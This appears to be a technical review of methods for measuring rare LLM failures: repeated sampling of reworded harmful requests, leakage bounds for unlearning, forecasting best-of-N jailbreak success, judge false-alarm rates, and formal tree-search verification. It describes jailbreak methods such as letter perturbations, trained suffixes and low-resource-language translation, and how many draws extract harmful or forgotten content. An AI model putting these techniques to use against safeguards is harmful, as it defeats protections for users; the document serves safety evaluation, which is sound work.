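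| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00009% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00001% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.02% | 45% |

Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates favours overestimates, so the experiment also included 100 ordinary samples for each of 100 requests. Llama 3.1 8B produced at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their worst rewrites. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Some rewrites are milder than the originals. For example, one request describes a credit card dispute as a way to "trick" a shop into giving a refund, and its rewrite omits that word. An answer to the milder version may do less harm, but this seems unlikely to explain million-fold differences.

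An auditor with a limited budget should therefore spread the draws over many wordings. Based on the Llama figures in the table, 10,000 draws with the original wording would have about a 0.1% chance of finding a harmful reply. Ten draws with each of the 25 rewrites, 250 in total, would have at least a 96% chance.

### Bounds on leaked facts

In unlearning, developers train a model to forget particular facts, such as personal data, while keeping its other abilities. A single leaked answer can do the harm, so the number of samples matters as much as it does for harmful requests.

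In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) compute an upper bound on the probability that a model leaks a fact it was supposed to forget. They draw n answers to a question and count the number s that contain the fact. The bound is the largest leak probability at which s or fewer leaks would occur with probability α. The true per-draw probability is below this bound with at least 1 − α confidence, whatever the model's output distribution.

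The experiments used n = 1,024 answers and α = 0.01. If none of the answers leaks, the upper bound on the leak probability is 1 − 0.01^(1/1024), or 0.45%. With ten leaks, the bound is about 2%.

Such a bound limits the chance of a leak on one more draw, but it quickly becomes weak over many draws. If the chance of a leak is 0.45% per draw, the chance of at least one leak in another 1,024 draws is 99%. A service that expects a million draws needs a per-draw probability nearer one in a hundred million, and an auditor would need about 460 million draws without a leak to show that for a single question.

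Some tests score answers on a scale from 0 to 1, for example by how much their wording overlaps with the correct answer. For these, Scholten and colleagues bound the probability that an answer scores above a chosen level by adding a margin of √(ln(1/α) / (2n)) to the observed share of such answers. With their values of n and α, the bound is at least 4.7%, even if no sampled answer scores above the level. Auditors who can reduce the question to "leaked or not" get a much tighter bound from the same samples.

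Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Its greedy answers suggested that it had forgotten, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound on the probability of a leak was above 10%. A bound of 10% corresponds to about 80 leaks in 1,024 draws, so the model gave the right answer to each of these questions at least about one time in 13. Every draw used top-p at 0.9, so plain sampling could leak more.

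They propose two remedies. The first adds a training penalty on entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its next-token probabilities, for questions about the forgotten facts. A small opposite term rewards entropy on other questions to keep those answers varied. The second changes the decoding rule so that the temperature is set to 0 once the average probability of the most likely token in a reply exceeds 0.9. After training with the penalty, replies exceed this threshold mostly on forgotten topics.

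Together these made answers about forgotten facts vary less, so sampling revealed less of what greedy decoding had hidden. Like a lower temperature, they help only if the model's most probable answer is safe. Anyone who runs the model's weights can also leave out the temperature change.

### The worst of k answers

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure how much the most revealing of k answers gives away. If each answer has a score S between 0 and 1 for how much it reveals, then

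leak@k = E[max(S₁, S₂, …, Sₖ)]

where E is the average over repeated sets of k draws. With scores of only 0 or 1 and a fixed leak probability p, this is the familiar probability of at least one failure in k draws.

To estimate leak@k for a question, they draw n answers, where n is at least k, and sort the scores from lowest to highest as s₁ to sₙ, with s₀ = 0. The estimate is

Σ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) × (1 − C(j−1, k) / C(n, k))

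where the sum runs over j from 1 to n and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose four answers score 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and k = 2. The formula gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 5/6 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.70. We get the same number by listing all six pairs of answers, taking the higher score in each pair (0.2, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1, 1), and averaging. This uses every answer, so it varies less from run to run than drawing k answers once and taking the highest score.

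The estimate for a single question is still coarse when k is close to n. Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 answers per question and went up to k = 128. At k = 128, one leaking answer among the 200 gives an estimate of 64%, and none gives 0%. The average over hundreds of questions is much more reliable.

The main test uses TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. Developers teach a model facts about 200 authors and then try to make it forget 20 of them. The model was Llama 3.2 1B, and a separate classifier checked whether each answer contained the forgotten fact. The table gives average results over 400 questions under plain sampling. NPO, BLUR-NPO, LoUK and PMC are earlier unlearning methods.

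| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Trained without the facts | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.602 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.070 | 0.149 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

The model trained without the facts has nothing to leak, but it scores 0.622 at k = 128, most likely because it guesses. A question about an author's genre has few plausible answers, and if each guess has a 5% chance of being right, the chance of at least one right answer in 128 attempts is 99.9%. Classifier mistakes may also add to the score. A score well above zero is therefore weak evidence that a model retains any of the facts, and the score of the model trained without them is a more sensible baseline than 0. By that standard, NPO still leaks, but BLUR-NPO's score is not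 evidence of remaining knowledge.

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a method called RULE, which starts from a model that has already had ordinary unlearning. The developer samples many answers to each question about the forgotten facts, adds any answers that leak those facts to the set of texts to forget, trains again on the larger set, and repeats the process. This makes leaks rare even over 128 draws, and the model kept its score on the facts it was meant to remember (0.397, against 0.369 without unlearning).

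RULE scores far below the model that never saw the facts, so it must have learned to avoid the right answers, which is different from not knowing them. Avoidance may be enough for a developer who only wants to keep the facts out of replies. The benchmark result could also overstate how well RULE works, because RULE trains on the same questions that the test uses. Given the results with rewritten requests, a test with reworded questions would be more convincing.

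On MUSE-News, a benchmark built from news articles, RULE had to generate its own training questions from the articles, and the gains were much smaller. At k = 128 it scored 0.68, compared with 0.79 for BLUR-NPO, 0.94 for NPO and 0.97 for the model without unlearning. On material it should have kept, it scored 0.20, compared with 0.32 without unlearning.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also tested the entropy training from Scholten and colleagues on TOFU. It leaked slightly more than plain NPO, scoring 0.764 against 0.745 at k = 128. But they used a different model from Scholten and colleagues, a learning rate ten times lower and no top-p cutoff, and they describe only the training part of the method. The result is poor for entropy training on its own, but it does not test the full proposal.

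Repeated draws reveal more only if the decoding settings let them differ. On TOFU, with top-p at 0.2, leakage stayed almost constant as the number of draws k grew, even at T = 1. A nucleus of 0.2 often contains a single token, so most draws return nearly the same answer. With T = 0.2 and no top-p cutoff, leakage rose clearly with k.

Averages over single draws hide this problem. For NPO, 19.0% of greedy answers and 20.5% of sampled answers leaked. Under sampling, questions that were safe with greedy decoding leaked 10.7% of the time, and questions that leaked with greedy decoding did so 62.4% of the time. These changes nearly cancel in the average, but someone who asks repeatedly can extract many more facts under sampling than under greedy decoding.

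### Why failures do not follow one exponential curve

The chance of at least one failure in n draws from one prompt can be calculated from that prompt's per-draw failure probability. No single probability works in the same formula for a set of prompts.

If half the prompts in a test set fail with probability 1% per draw and the other half with probability 0.001%, the average failure probability is about 0.5%.

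| Draws per prompt | Forecast from the average probability | Actual share of prompts with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 39.5% | 31.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 50.5% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 54.8% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 81.6% |

The forecast for 1,000 draws is far too high because very few prompts in the second group have failed by then. An auditor who saw only the actual results for 1,000 and 10,000 draws could make the opposite mistake and conclude that almost half of the prompts would never fail.

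Real prompts have many different probabilities, which tends to smooth out the steps in this example. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. (This α has nothing to do with the confidence level above.) Given its probability, each prompt's number of failures then follows the usual binomial distribution, so statisticians call the combination a Beta-Binomial model. Feng and colleagues prove that, for large N, the share of prompts without any failure after N draws is approximately

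[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. This is a power law, which falls much more slowly than an exponential.

The exponent comes from the prompts with the smallest failure probabilities. After N draws, the prompts that remain without a failure are mostly those whose probability is below about 1/N. In a Beta distribution, the share of prompts below a small value x is proportional to x^α. Each tenfold increase in draws therefore multiplies the remaining share by 10^(−α), which is about 0.4 when α = 0.4.

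Reisizadeh and colleagues fitted a similar curve to leak@k, with the remaining share proportional to k^(−γ). The curve fits some methods better than others. For NPO, it gives 0.73 at k = 128, close to the measured 0.745. For LoUK, it gives 0.36 at k = 16 and 0.52 at k = 128, while the measured values are 0.288 and 0.602. Because LoUK's leakage starts low and then rises faster than the curve, extrapolating the curve to thousands of draws would probably understate the risk.

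### Forecasting from small samples

If the power law holds, an auditor can test each prompt a modest number of times and calculate what would happen over many more draws. Let F(n) be the measured share of prompts with at least one failure in n draws. The forecast that Feng and colleagues prefer is

F(N) = 1 − (1 − F(n)) × (n/N)^α

If half of the prompts fail within 100 draws and α = 0.4, this gives 80% at 1,000 draws and 92% at 10,000.

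They estimate α and β from the number of failures per prompt, allowing for the noise in counts from few draws. The simpler method uses each prompt's observed failure rate as its true failure probability, so it assigns a probability of zero to a prompt with no failures in 100 draws. But a prompt with a true failure probability of 0.1% shows no failures in 100 draws about 90% of the time, and it fails at least once in 1,000 draws about 63% of the time.

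Feng and colleagues tested both forecasting methods on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with three jailbreak methods, two target models and two judges. Each attempt also generated a new attack prompt, so the draws vary in both prompt and reply. They used 100 attempts per request to forecast the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Their method's forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, and the simpler method's by 12.04.

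This is a large improvement, but nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, which is the wrong direction for a safety claim. Two were too high, and one was exact because every request had succeeded. The worst forecast was 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%, so an auditor should probably add a margin. A tenfold extrapolation is also little evidence about a service that handles millions of requests, because the effect of a small error in α grows with the ratio N/n.

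The Beta model also implies that every prompt will fail if sampled enough times, since it gives no prompt a failure probability of exactly 0. This fits plain sampling but not greedy decoding or nucleus sampling with a low p, where some prompts cannot produce a harmful reply and the curve should level off below 100%. The fitted α and β therefore apply only to the decoding rule and prompt set used to fit them.

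A different forecast concerns prompts that nobody has tested yet. Angell and colleagues ask how likely it is that at least one of n new prompts has a failure probability above some level τ. If the new prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, the answer is

1 − G(τ)ⁿ

where G(τ) is the share of prompts with a failure probability of at most τ. For example, if 1% of tested prompts fail more than one time in ten, then 100 new prompts will include at least one such prompt with probability 63%.

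The researchers divided the 7,725 rewritten requests at random, used 30% to estimate G, and accurately predicted the results for the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because different rewrites of the same request appeared in both groups. Predicting results for entirely new kinds of request would be harder. An auditor who never saw a failure probability above 30% also can't use this formula to estimate how often a higher one would occur.

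Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in samples, provides methods for extrapolating beyond the highest observation. According to Angell and colleagues, Jones and colleagues used it in 2025 to forecast rare behaviours of language models. Estimating the total probability of a harmful reply took too much computation, so Jones and colleagues used the probability of one specific harmful text as a proxy. This proxy could rank prompts wrongly because, as with the jailbreak oracle, the probability of one text does not limit the total. Importance sampling could estimate the total instead.

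### Does the order of models change?

Developers often use safety tests to compare models. A greedy test would suffice for this if drawing more samples raised every model's failure rate without changing the ranking. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that the ranking of unlearning methods under greedy decoding held in almost all their tests as they changed the temperature, top-p and k. But Angell and colleagues report that the ranking of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B changed after 1,000 samples per request.

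The evidence conflicts less than these summaries suggest. The greedy results for Llama and Qwen both round to 1.6%, about five requests each, so the greedy test hardly distinguished the two models. After 10,000 samples they were ten percentage points apart. The unlearning results also include a change of order on TOFU, where LoUK leaked less than half as much as BLUR-NPO at k = 1, slightly less at k = 64 (0.480 against 0.496), and more at k = 128.

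Feng and colleagues found a clearer reversal between two jailbreak methods against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. One method randomly alters the letters of a request, and the other uses a trained model to write a suffix for it. The random alterations succeeded less often on the first attempt but had overtaken the suffixes by 15 attempts.

Such reversals happen when the models' failure probabilities are distributed differently across prompts. Suppose model A fails every prompt with probability 1%, while model B always fails on 5% of prompts and never on the rest. In a single draw, A fails on 1% of prompts and B on 5%. Over 1,000 draws, A fails at least once on almost all prompts, while B still fails on 5%. As the number of draws grows, the order depends less on the average failure probability and more on the share of prompts with probabilities near 0.

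Unlearning methods applied to the same base model and the same facts may have similarly shaped distributions, which could explain why their ranking mostly stayed the same. Such similarity is less likely among models from different companies. A greedy test might be enough to choose between two methods that differ widely, as RULE and NPO do, but comparing methods that perform similarly requires roughly as many draws as users or attackers will make.

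### Judge errors over many draws

Judges make mistakes, and drawing more replies gives them more chances to do so. Let p be the true per-draw failure probability, f the false alarm rate (the share of harmless replies that the judge marks as harmful), and m the share of harmful replies that it misses. The probability that the judge marks a given reply as harmful is

p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

If a prompt never produces a harmful reply, p is 0 and any failure the judge reports is a false alarm. The table shows how often the judge would report at least one.

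| False alarm rate | 1 draw | 100 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

A judge that correctly classifies 99% of harmless replies is accurate enough for a test with one reply per prompt. It is not accurate enough for a test with 10,000, because it would wrongly flag about 100 replies per prompt even if all of them were harmless.

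Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each and without any jailbreak, at temperature 0.8 (the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally), top-k 40 and top-p 0.9. With one reply per request, none of their three judges found a failure. With 100 replies per request, a keyword filter found a failure for all 50 requests, while Qwen3-30B, scoring the replies by StrongREJECT's written criteria, found one for 25 of them.

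The keyword filter counts a reply as a successful attack if it contains none of the listed refusal phrases, so garbled text also counts. With this many samples per request, a filter that misread one harmless reply in 20 would have about a 75% chance of recording a success on all 50 requests. The 50% result is more credible, but it is uncertain because the published accuracy checks for StrongREJECT used a different model as the judge.

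Some false alarms are systematic. Nguyen and colleagues also translated the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Hmong, and translated the replies back into English. Across three models, the keyword filter counted 96.0% of these attacks as successful, while the Qwen3 judge counted 2.7%. They found that 31 of the 50 final replies selected for one model were translations of the request rather than answers to it. Such a reply contains no refusal phrase, so the filter always counts it as a success.

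The harmfulness judge in the 10,000-draw experiment cannot have been this unreliable. If it had the same false alarm rate on every reply from Olmo 3 7B, that rate was at most about 0.002%, because a higher one would have flagged more than the 17.9% of requests that it flagged. At the same rate, false alarms would account for at most 17.9% of the requests to Llama 3.1 8B, compared with the 74.0% that the experiment found. However, the two models' replies may not be equally easy to judge. In one example from Angell and colleagues, Llama offers "general information" about how people make fake passports and warns that doing so is illegal. The judge scored this reply at exactly 0.75, the threshold for harm. If Llama writes more of these borderline replies than Olmo does, part of the gap between the models depends on where the threshold lies.

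More draws can make up for failures the judge misses, as long as the misses are random. A judge that misses half of the harmful replies halves the chance of detecting a failure on each draw, so twice as many draws are needed. But if the judge never detects some kind of harm, no number of draws will reveal it.

An auditor can rely on a judge to measure failure probabilities around one in 10,000 only if the judge's false alarm rate is well below that. To show with 99% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, the auditor would need to test the judge on about 46,000 harmless replies and see no false alarms. Jiang and colleagues checked their judge on 272 replies, which was reasonable for a test with five draws per prompt but would be far too few here.

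It takes less work to have a person or a more accurate model read only the replies that the judge flagged. If harmful replies are rare and the judge is reasonably good, 10,000 draws produce only a handful of flagged replies per prompt. Checking them removes the false alarms but does not recover harmful replies that the judge missed, so the corrected figure can still be too low.

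## Formal verification with the decoding rule as an input

An estimate from random draws can be wrong by chance. A verifier with access to the model's next-token probabilities can avoid this error, because the product rule gives the exact probability of any output. By adding the probabilities of enough outputs, the verifier can prove that the failure probability lies between two numbers. The decoding rule is an input to the calculation, so the result holds only for that rule.

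### The tree of outputs

The possible outputs form a tree. Its root is the empty output, each branch adds one token, and a complete output is a path from the root to an end token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 32 tokens per output, the tree has about 10¹⁶⁰ paths, so verifiers expand only a small part of it. Each expansion takes one forward pass (one run of the network), which gives the probability of every token that could follow a prefix.

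At any point, each possible output belongs to one of three groups: outputs that the verifier has found acceptable, outputs that it has found to be failures, and outputs that it has not resolved. This gives

P(found to fail) ≤ P(failure) ≤ P(found to fail) + P(unresolved)

The gap between the two bounds is exactly the unresolved probability.

In a toy example from *BEAVER*, a user asks for a list of all the files in a directory, and the model answers with a shell command. The command fails the check if it contains "rm" (which deletes files), "chmod" (which changes permissions) or "/etc/passwd" (a sensitive system file). The first token is "ls" with probability 0.60, "echo" with 0.15, "rm" with 0.12, "chmod" with 0.05, "cat" with 0.05, and the end token with 0.03. The verifier always expands the most probable unresolved prefix.

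| Forward pass | Prefix expanded | Acceptable | Failure | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 2 | ls | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| 3 | ls -la | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 4 | echo | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 5 | echo ~ | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The verifier counts "rm" and "chmod" as failures after the first pass, because no later token can make those commands acceptable. It can't yet classify "cat", which prints a file, because the next token might be "/etc/passwd". After five passes, the verifier has proved that the failure probability under plain sampling is between 17% and 34%.

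The logits do not depend on the decoding rule, so the same five passes also give bounds for other rules.

| Decoding rule | Failure probability at least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 17% | 34% |
| T = 0.5 | 4.2% | 9.4% |
| Top-p 0.8 | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| Top-p 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 |

Top-p at 0.7 keeps only "ls" and "echo" as first tokens, and every remaining path ends within the explored part of the tree. The computed probability of zero therefore proves that this system never produces a forbidden command. At 0.8 the nucleus also includes "rm", whose probability after rescaling is 0.12 / 0.87, or 13.8%.

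### How BEAVER searches

The first version of *BEAVER* handled only prefix-closed constraints, meaning that once a prefix breaks the constraint, every continuation does too. "Never contains rm" is prefix-closed. "Is a date in the form 2024-10-15" is not, because the prefix "2024" breaks it but can still be extended to a valid date. The usual fix is to check instead whether the prefix can still be completed correctly.

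A later revision accepts any test that a program can apply to complete outputs, and uses prefix-closure only to save time by discarding bad branches early. Harmfulness may not be prefix-closed. If a reply begins to answer a dangerous request and then withdraws, a judge might mark the opening as harmful but not the whole reply.

The bounds hold after every step because no probability is lost. When the verifier expands a prefix, it divides the prefix's probability among its continuations, which all start unresolved. When it checks a complete output, it moves that output's probability out of the unresolved group. An auditor can therefore stop at any time and still have valid bounds. To save memory, the verifier ignores very unlikely tokens, but it keeps their total probability in the unresolved group.

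The order of expansion affects only the speed. The program always expands the most probable unresolved prefix and stops when none has a probability above a tolerance ε. A prefix is always at least as probable as its continuations, so the program expands exactly the incomplete prefixes with probability above ε. Any verifier that explores the tree this way must expand the same prefixes to reach the same tolerance, so no other order is faster. Prefixes of the same length are mutually exclusive, so fewer than 1/ε of them at each length have probability above ε. With ε = 0.001 and a 32-token limit, the program needs fewer than 32,000 passes.

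The tolerance ε limits the probability of each unresolved prefix, but not their total probability. On a secure coding test with ε = 0.001, the average gap for Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, was 0.247 because thousands of unlikely continuations together held about a quarter of the probability.

### Results against a sampling verifier

*BEAVER* compares its method with a baseline that draws complete outputs at random and adds the exact probability of each new one to the acceptable or failing total. The baseline's bounds are equally sound, but it wastes forward passes on repeated outputs and on prefixes that many outputs share. The paper's first version reports that, with the same number of forward passes, BEAVER produced bounds six to eight times tighter and identified three to four times as many high-risk prompts.

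The revised experiments use five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and 300 prompts per task, most of which include text pressuring the model to misbehave. A prompt counts as risky if the verifier proves that the model satisfies the constraint less than 90% of the time, safe if it proves that the model satisfies it at least 90% of the time, and open if it proves neither.

The tree search's advantage over sampling depends on the task. In a privacy test, where the model may reveal a real email address, the two methods gave nearly the same verdicts, but sampling needed 236 to 264 passes per prompt and the tree search needed 15 to 26. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on toxic text, the tree search proved 93 prompts risky in about 175,000 passes, while sampling proved 4 in about 740,000. On secure code, the tree search found 97 risky prompts for the same model and sampling found 95. The tree search probably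 does better on toxic text because toxic replies have many wordings. Once a toxic word appears, the tree search can count every continuation as a failure, while sampling has to find them one by one.

Sampling replies and counting failures, as in the tests with many draws, can also estimate the probability. *BEAVER* does not compare its bounds with this method for single prompts. On secure code, *BEAVER* used about 1,160 forward passes of Qwen3-4B per prompt at ε = 0.001, enough to generate 36 replies of 32 tokens. Counting failures among 36 replies gives a 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.34 wide, depending on the number of failures, which is roughly as precise as the average gap of 0.247 between *BEAVER*'s bounds.

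Counting takes far fewer passes than tree search when the auditor needs more precision. On the secure-code test, each tenfold reduction in ε made tree search use about 5.3 times as many passes but narrowed the gap by only 38%. If this trend continued, tree search would need around 80 million passes per prompt to reach a gap of 0.01. Counting reaches an interval of that width with about 38,000 replies, or 1.2 million passes, if the auditor accepts a 5% chance that the interval is wrong. Tree search is the better choice when outputs are short and a few of them have most of the probability, as in the privacy test.

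### Bounds for rare failures

Counting failures in sampled replies is a poor way to prove that a rare failure can happen, because the lower bound on its probability stays at 0 until a failure appears. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues tested one prompt at two temperatures and found no harmful replies at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

The method searches the tree for harmful outputs, using a direction in the network's internal activations to decide which branches to explore. It finds this direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless replies. It then adds up the probabilities that the original model gives to the harmful outputs it finds. This sum is a lower bound on the true failure probability even if the direction is misleading, because the direction affects only which branches the method explores. Importance sampling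 lacks this guarantee, since a single run can overestimate the failure probability.

A lower bound on failure probability can prove a model unsafe but never safe. In *BEAVER*'s comparison on 50 prompts per task, a reimplementation of the method by Nazeri and colleagues proved 6 to 20 prompts risky, depending on the task and model, while the best-first search proved 8 to 47. But the test counts a prompt as risky only if its failure probability is above 10%, so it provides little evidence about the very rare failures that the steered search was designed to find.

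### The same prompts under other decoding rules

The main experiments in *BEAVER* verify plain sampling. At each step the program follows at most 500 tokens from the top 99% of the probability. It doesn't rescale their probabilities, so the cutoff widens the gap between the bounds without changing the distribution. Verifying top-p sampling requires rescaling. The revised paper does this for Qwen3-4B under several decoding rules, with the same 300 prompts for each task. The table gives the number of risky, safe and open prompts.

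| Decoding rule | Secure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 103 / 53 / 144 | 52 / 144 / 104 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 106 / 101 / 93 | 50 / 159 / 91 |
| T = 0.75 | 102 / 100 / 98 | 45 / 170 / 85 |
| T = 0.5 | 98 / 148 / 54 | 44 / 203 / 53 |
| T = 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 102 / 189 / 9 | 45 / 234 / 21 |
| Greedy | 85 / 215 / 0 | 31 / 269 / 0 |

Most of the changes in verdict are from open to safe. Many of those prompts may also have been safe under plain sampling, but with too much unresolved probability for a proof, so the change doesn't show that sharper decoding made them safer. Sharper decoding also leaves fewer outputs to check, so verification takes less computation. On secure code, the average number of passes fell from 1,134 under plain sampling to 305 under the combined settings and 27 under greedy decoding.

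At least 18 of the secure-code prompts and 21 of the toxicity prompts pass under greedy decoding but have a failure probability above 10% under plain sampling, so a greedy test would miss this risk.

Top-p at 0.9 can make a 32-token reply up to 29 times as likely, so a failure probability just under 10% could in theory rise to 100%. In the test, the number of risky secure-code prompts rose only from 103 to 106. The increase was far smaller than the worst case the proofs allow, but an auditor could learn that only by verifying the second rule directly.

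### Generation as a Markov chain

Formal verification has tools for Markov chains, which are systems that move at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A language model's next token depends on all the text so far, so text generation is a Markov chain if each state is the whole prefix. A program called a model checker can then calculate the exact probability of reaching any chosen kind of state.

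*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies formal verification to models such as Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B at temperature 1. At each step, the method keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold α or there are k of them, and assigns the remaining probability to a single terminal state. With α = 0.9 and k = 5, Gross et al. calculated a 33% probability that Gemma 7B, prompted with the opening words of *Lolita*, would continue with five tokens closely matching the original, compared with 6% for Gemma 2B.

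The truncation Gross and colleagues use resembles combined top-p and top-k sampling, except that they deliberately do not rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep. Their results are exact for the reduced chain but only lower bounds for plain sampling. With α = 0.8, the terminal state can hold 67% of the probability after five tokens, or more if the limit of k tokens applies first. To verify top-p sampling at 0.8 instead, they would have to remove the k limit and rescale at every step, and no probability would then go to the terminal state.

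Spieker and colleagues, the same three researchers, later turned the method into one with explicit upper bounds. Their program keeps every token with a probability of at least 0.5%, drops paths whose total probability falls below one in 10,000, and stops after 20 tokens. It records separately the probability that it loses to low-probability branches, invalid prefixes and the length limit. If D is the chain, M the model and φ a property of complete outputs, their theorem states that

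P_D(φ) ≤ P_M(φ) ≤ P_D(φ) + P_D(low probability) + P_D(invalid) + P_D(length limit)

The lower bound holds because every retained path is a real output with its original probability. The upper bound assumes all the lost probability belonged to outputs that satisfy φ. If no continuation of an invalid prefix can satisfy φ, as in their grammar, the "invalid" term drops out.

The first test used the small network, with a vocabulary of 53 tokens, that plans manufacturing steps for a part. The version trained on 15% of the data had perfect test accuracy but put 9.3% of its probability on other plans, and the program lost that share in the branches it cut. With 70% of the data, the share fell to 2.6%.

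Part of this remainder is hard to remove. When Spieker and colleagues lowered the token threshold to 0.01% and the path limit to one in a million, about 1.9% of the 70% model's probability was still unresolved. They also reopened the five most important cut branches in each of five rounds, on 50 parts per model. For the model trained on 30% of the data, this reduced the median unresolved probability from 4.8% to 3.5%.

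Every plan should start with one shape-giving step, followed by any cutting steps and then any finishing steps. None of the retained plans broke this rule for versions trained on at least 10% of the data, but this doesn't prove that the model never breaks it. For the version trained on 15% of the data, the average probability of a misordered plan could be anywhere from 0 to 9.3%. The program found violations for the weakest version, trained on 1% of the data. The most probable one begins with grinding, a finishing step, and has a probability of 0.35%, although greedy decoding never produces it.

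### The operating envelope over temperature

Spieker and colleagues define coverage as the share of parts for which the program proves that the model produces a correctly ordered plan with probability at least 90%. At T = 1, coverage was 25% for the model trained on 10% of the data, 58% for 15%, 97% for 30%, and 100% for 50% and above. None of these models had a misordered plan among its retained paths, so coverage rose only because models trained on more data left less probability in cut branches.

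They then repeated the verification at temperatures of 0.5, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 2.0 for four of the versions. For the versions trained on 30% and 70% of the data, coverage stayed at 0.97 or more up to T = 1.0 and dropped sharply at 1.3. They conclude that the safe operating range is T ≤ 1.0. Coverage for the version trained on 1% never reached 0.90 and was 0.789 even at T = 0.5.

Part of the drop in coverage at T = 1.3 comes from probability that the program no longer tracked. Suppose that at each of ten steps the right token has probability 99% and the other 52 tokens share the remaining 1% equally. At T = 1, the program retains the right plan with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the part passes. At T = 1.3, the right token's probability falls to 93.2% and each other token's rises from 0.02% to 0.13%. That is still below the 0.5% threshold, so the program doesn't track those tokens. The retained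 probability is then about 50%, so the part no longer counts towards coverage, although the program has found no bad plan.

The envelope is therefore conservative, and it doesn't show that the model fails above T = 1.0. Some of the untracked plans are probably misordered, since replacing a step at random will often break the order. An auditor could find out by lowering the threshold, though this creates many more states to check. Publishing both the upper and lower bounds would at least show whether a drop in coverage comes from proven failures or from missing information.

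The sweep tested only three temperatures at or below 1.0, but for the version trained on 70% of the data, the result holds at every temperature in that range. At T = 1 the program retained a single plan for each part, with a probability of at least 90%. A plan that probable must use the most probable token at every step, and lowering the temperature never reduces that token's probability. The guarantee at T = 1 therefore holds down to greedy decoding. This argument would not work for a model that divides its probability among several good plans.

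### Best-of-n with a checker as the selector

Once the program has the probability P that one draw satisfies a property, it can calculate the chance that at least one of n draws satisfies it, without running the model again. Spieker and colleagues did this for ten draws from the version trained on 1% of the data, averaging over all parts. A checker returns one of the ten plans that follows the ordering rule. For comparison, the last column gives the chance that at least one of the ten plans exactly matches the reference plan.

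| Temperature | At least one correctly ordered plan | At least one plan that matches the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 1.3 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2.0 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

Greedy decoding matched the reference plan for 47% of parts. Ten draws at T = 0.5 could improve on this, but only if there were a way to identify the right plan among them. A program that checks the order of steps can't do that. A deployed system could guarantee a correctly ordered plan, but the plan may still be wrong for the part.

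The result depends heavily on temperature. Someone who relied on the figure of 1.00 but ran the system at T = 1.0 could be sure of a correctly ordered plan for only about half of the parts on average. The true figures at the higher temperatures may be better, because the program counts only the plans it retained, and at T = 1.0 its count left out 86% of this version's probability.

### How far the methods reach

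The longest outputs in these experiments are 32 tokens, or about two dozen words.

| Study | Model | Longest output | Average time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spieker and colleagues | Manufacturing plans, 53 tokens in the vocabulary | 20 tokens | under a second |
| Spieker and colleagues | Molecules, about 2,700 tokens | 20 tokens | 9 minutes |
| *BEAVER*, secure code | Five models, up to 70 billion parameters | 32 tokens | 2 minutes |

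Gross and colleagues took over 13 hours to build and check one chain of about 255,000 states for five-token outputs from Mistral 7B. Their program expands every retained branch to the full length, while *BEAVER* uses its passes on the most probable prefixes. The *BEAVER* runs used one or two data-centre GPUs and checked 32 prompts at a time.

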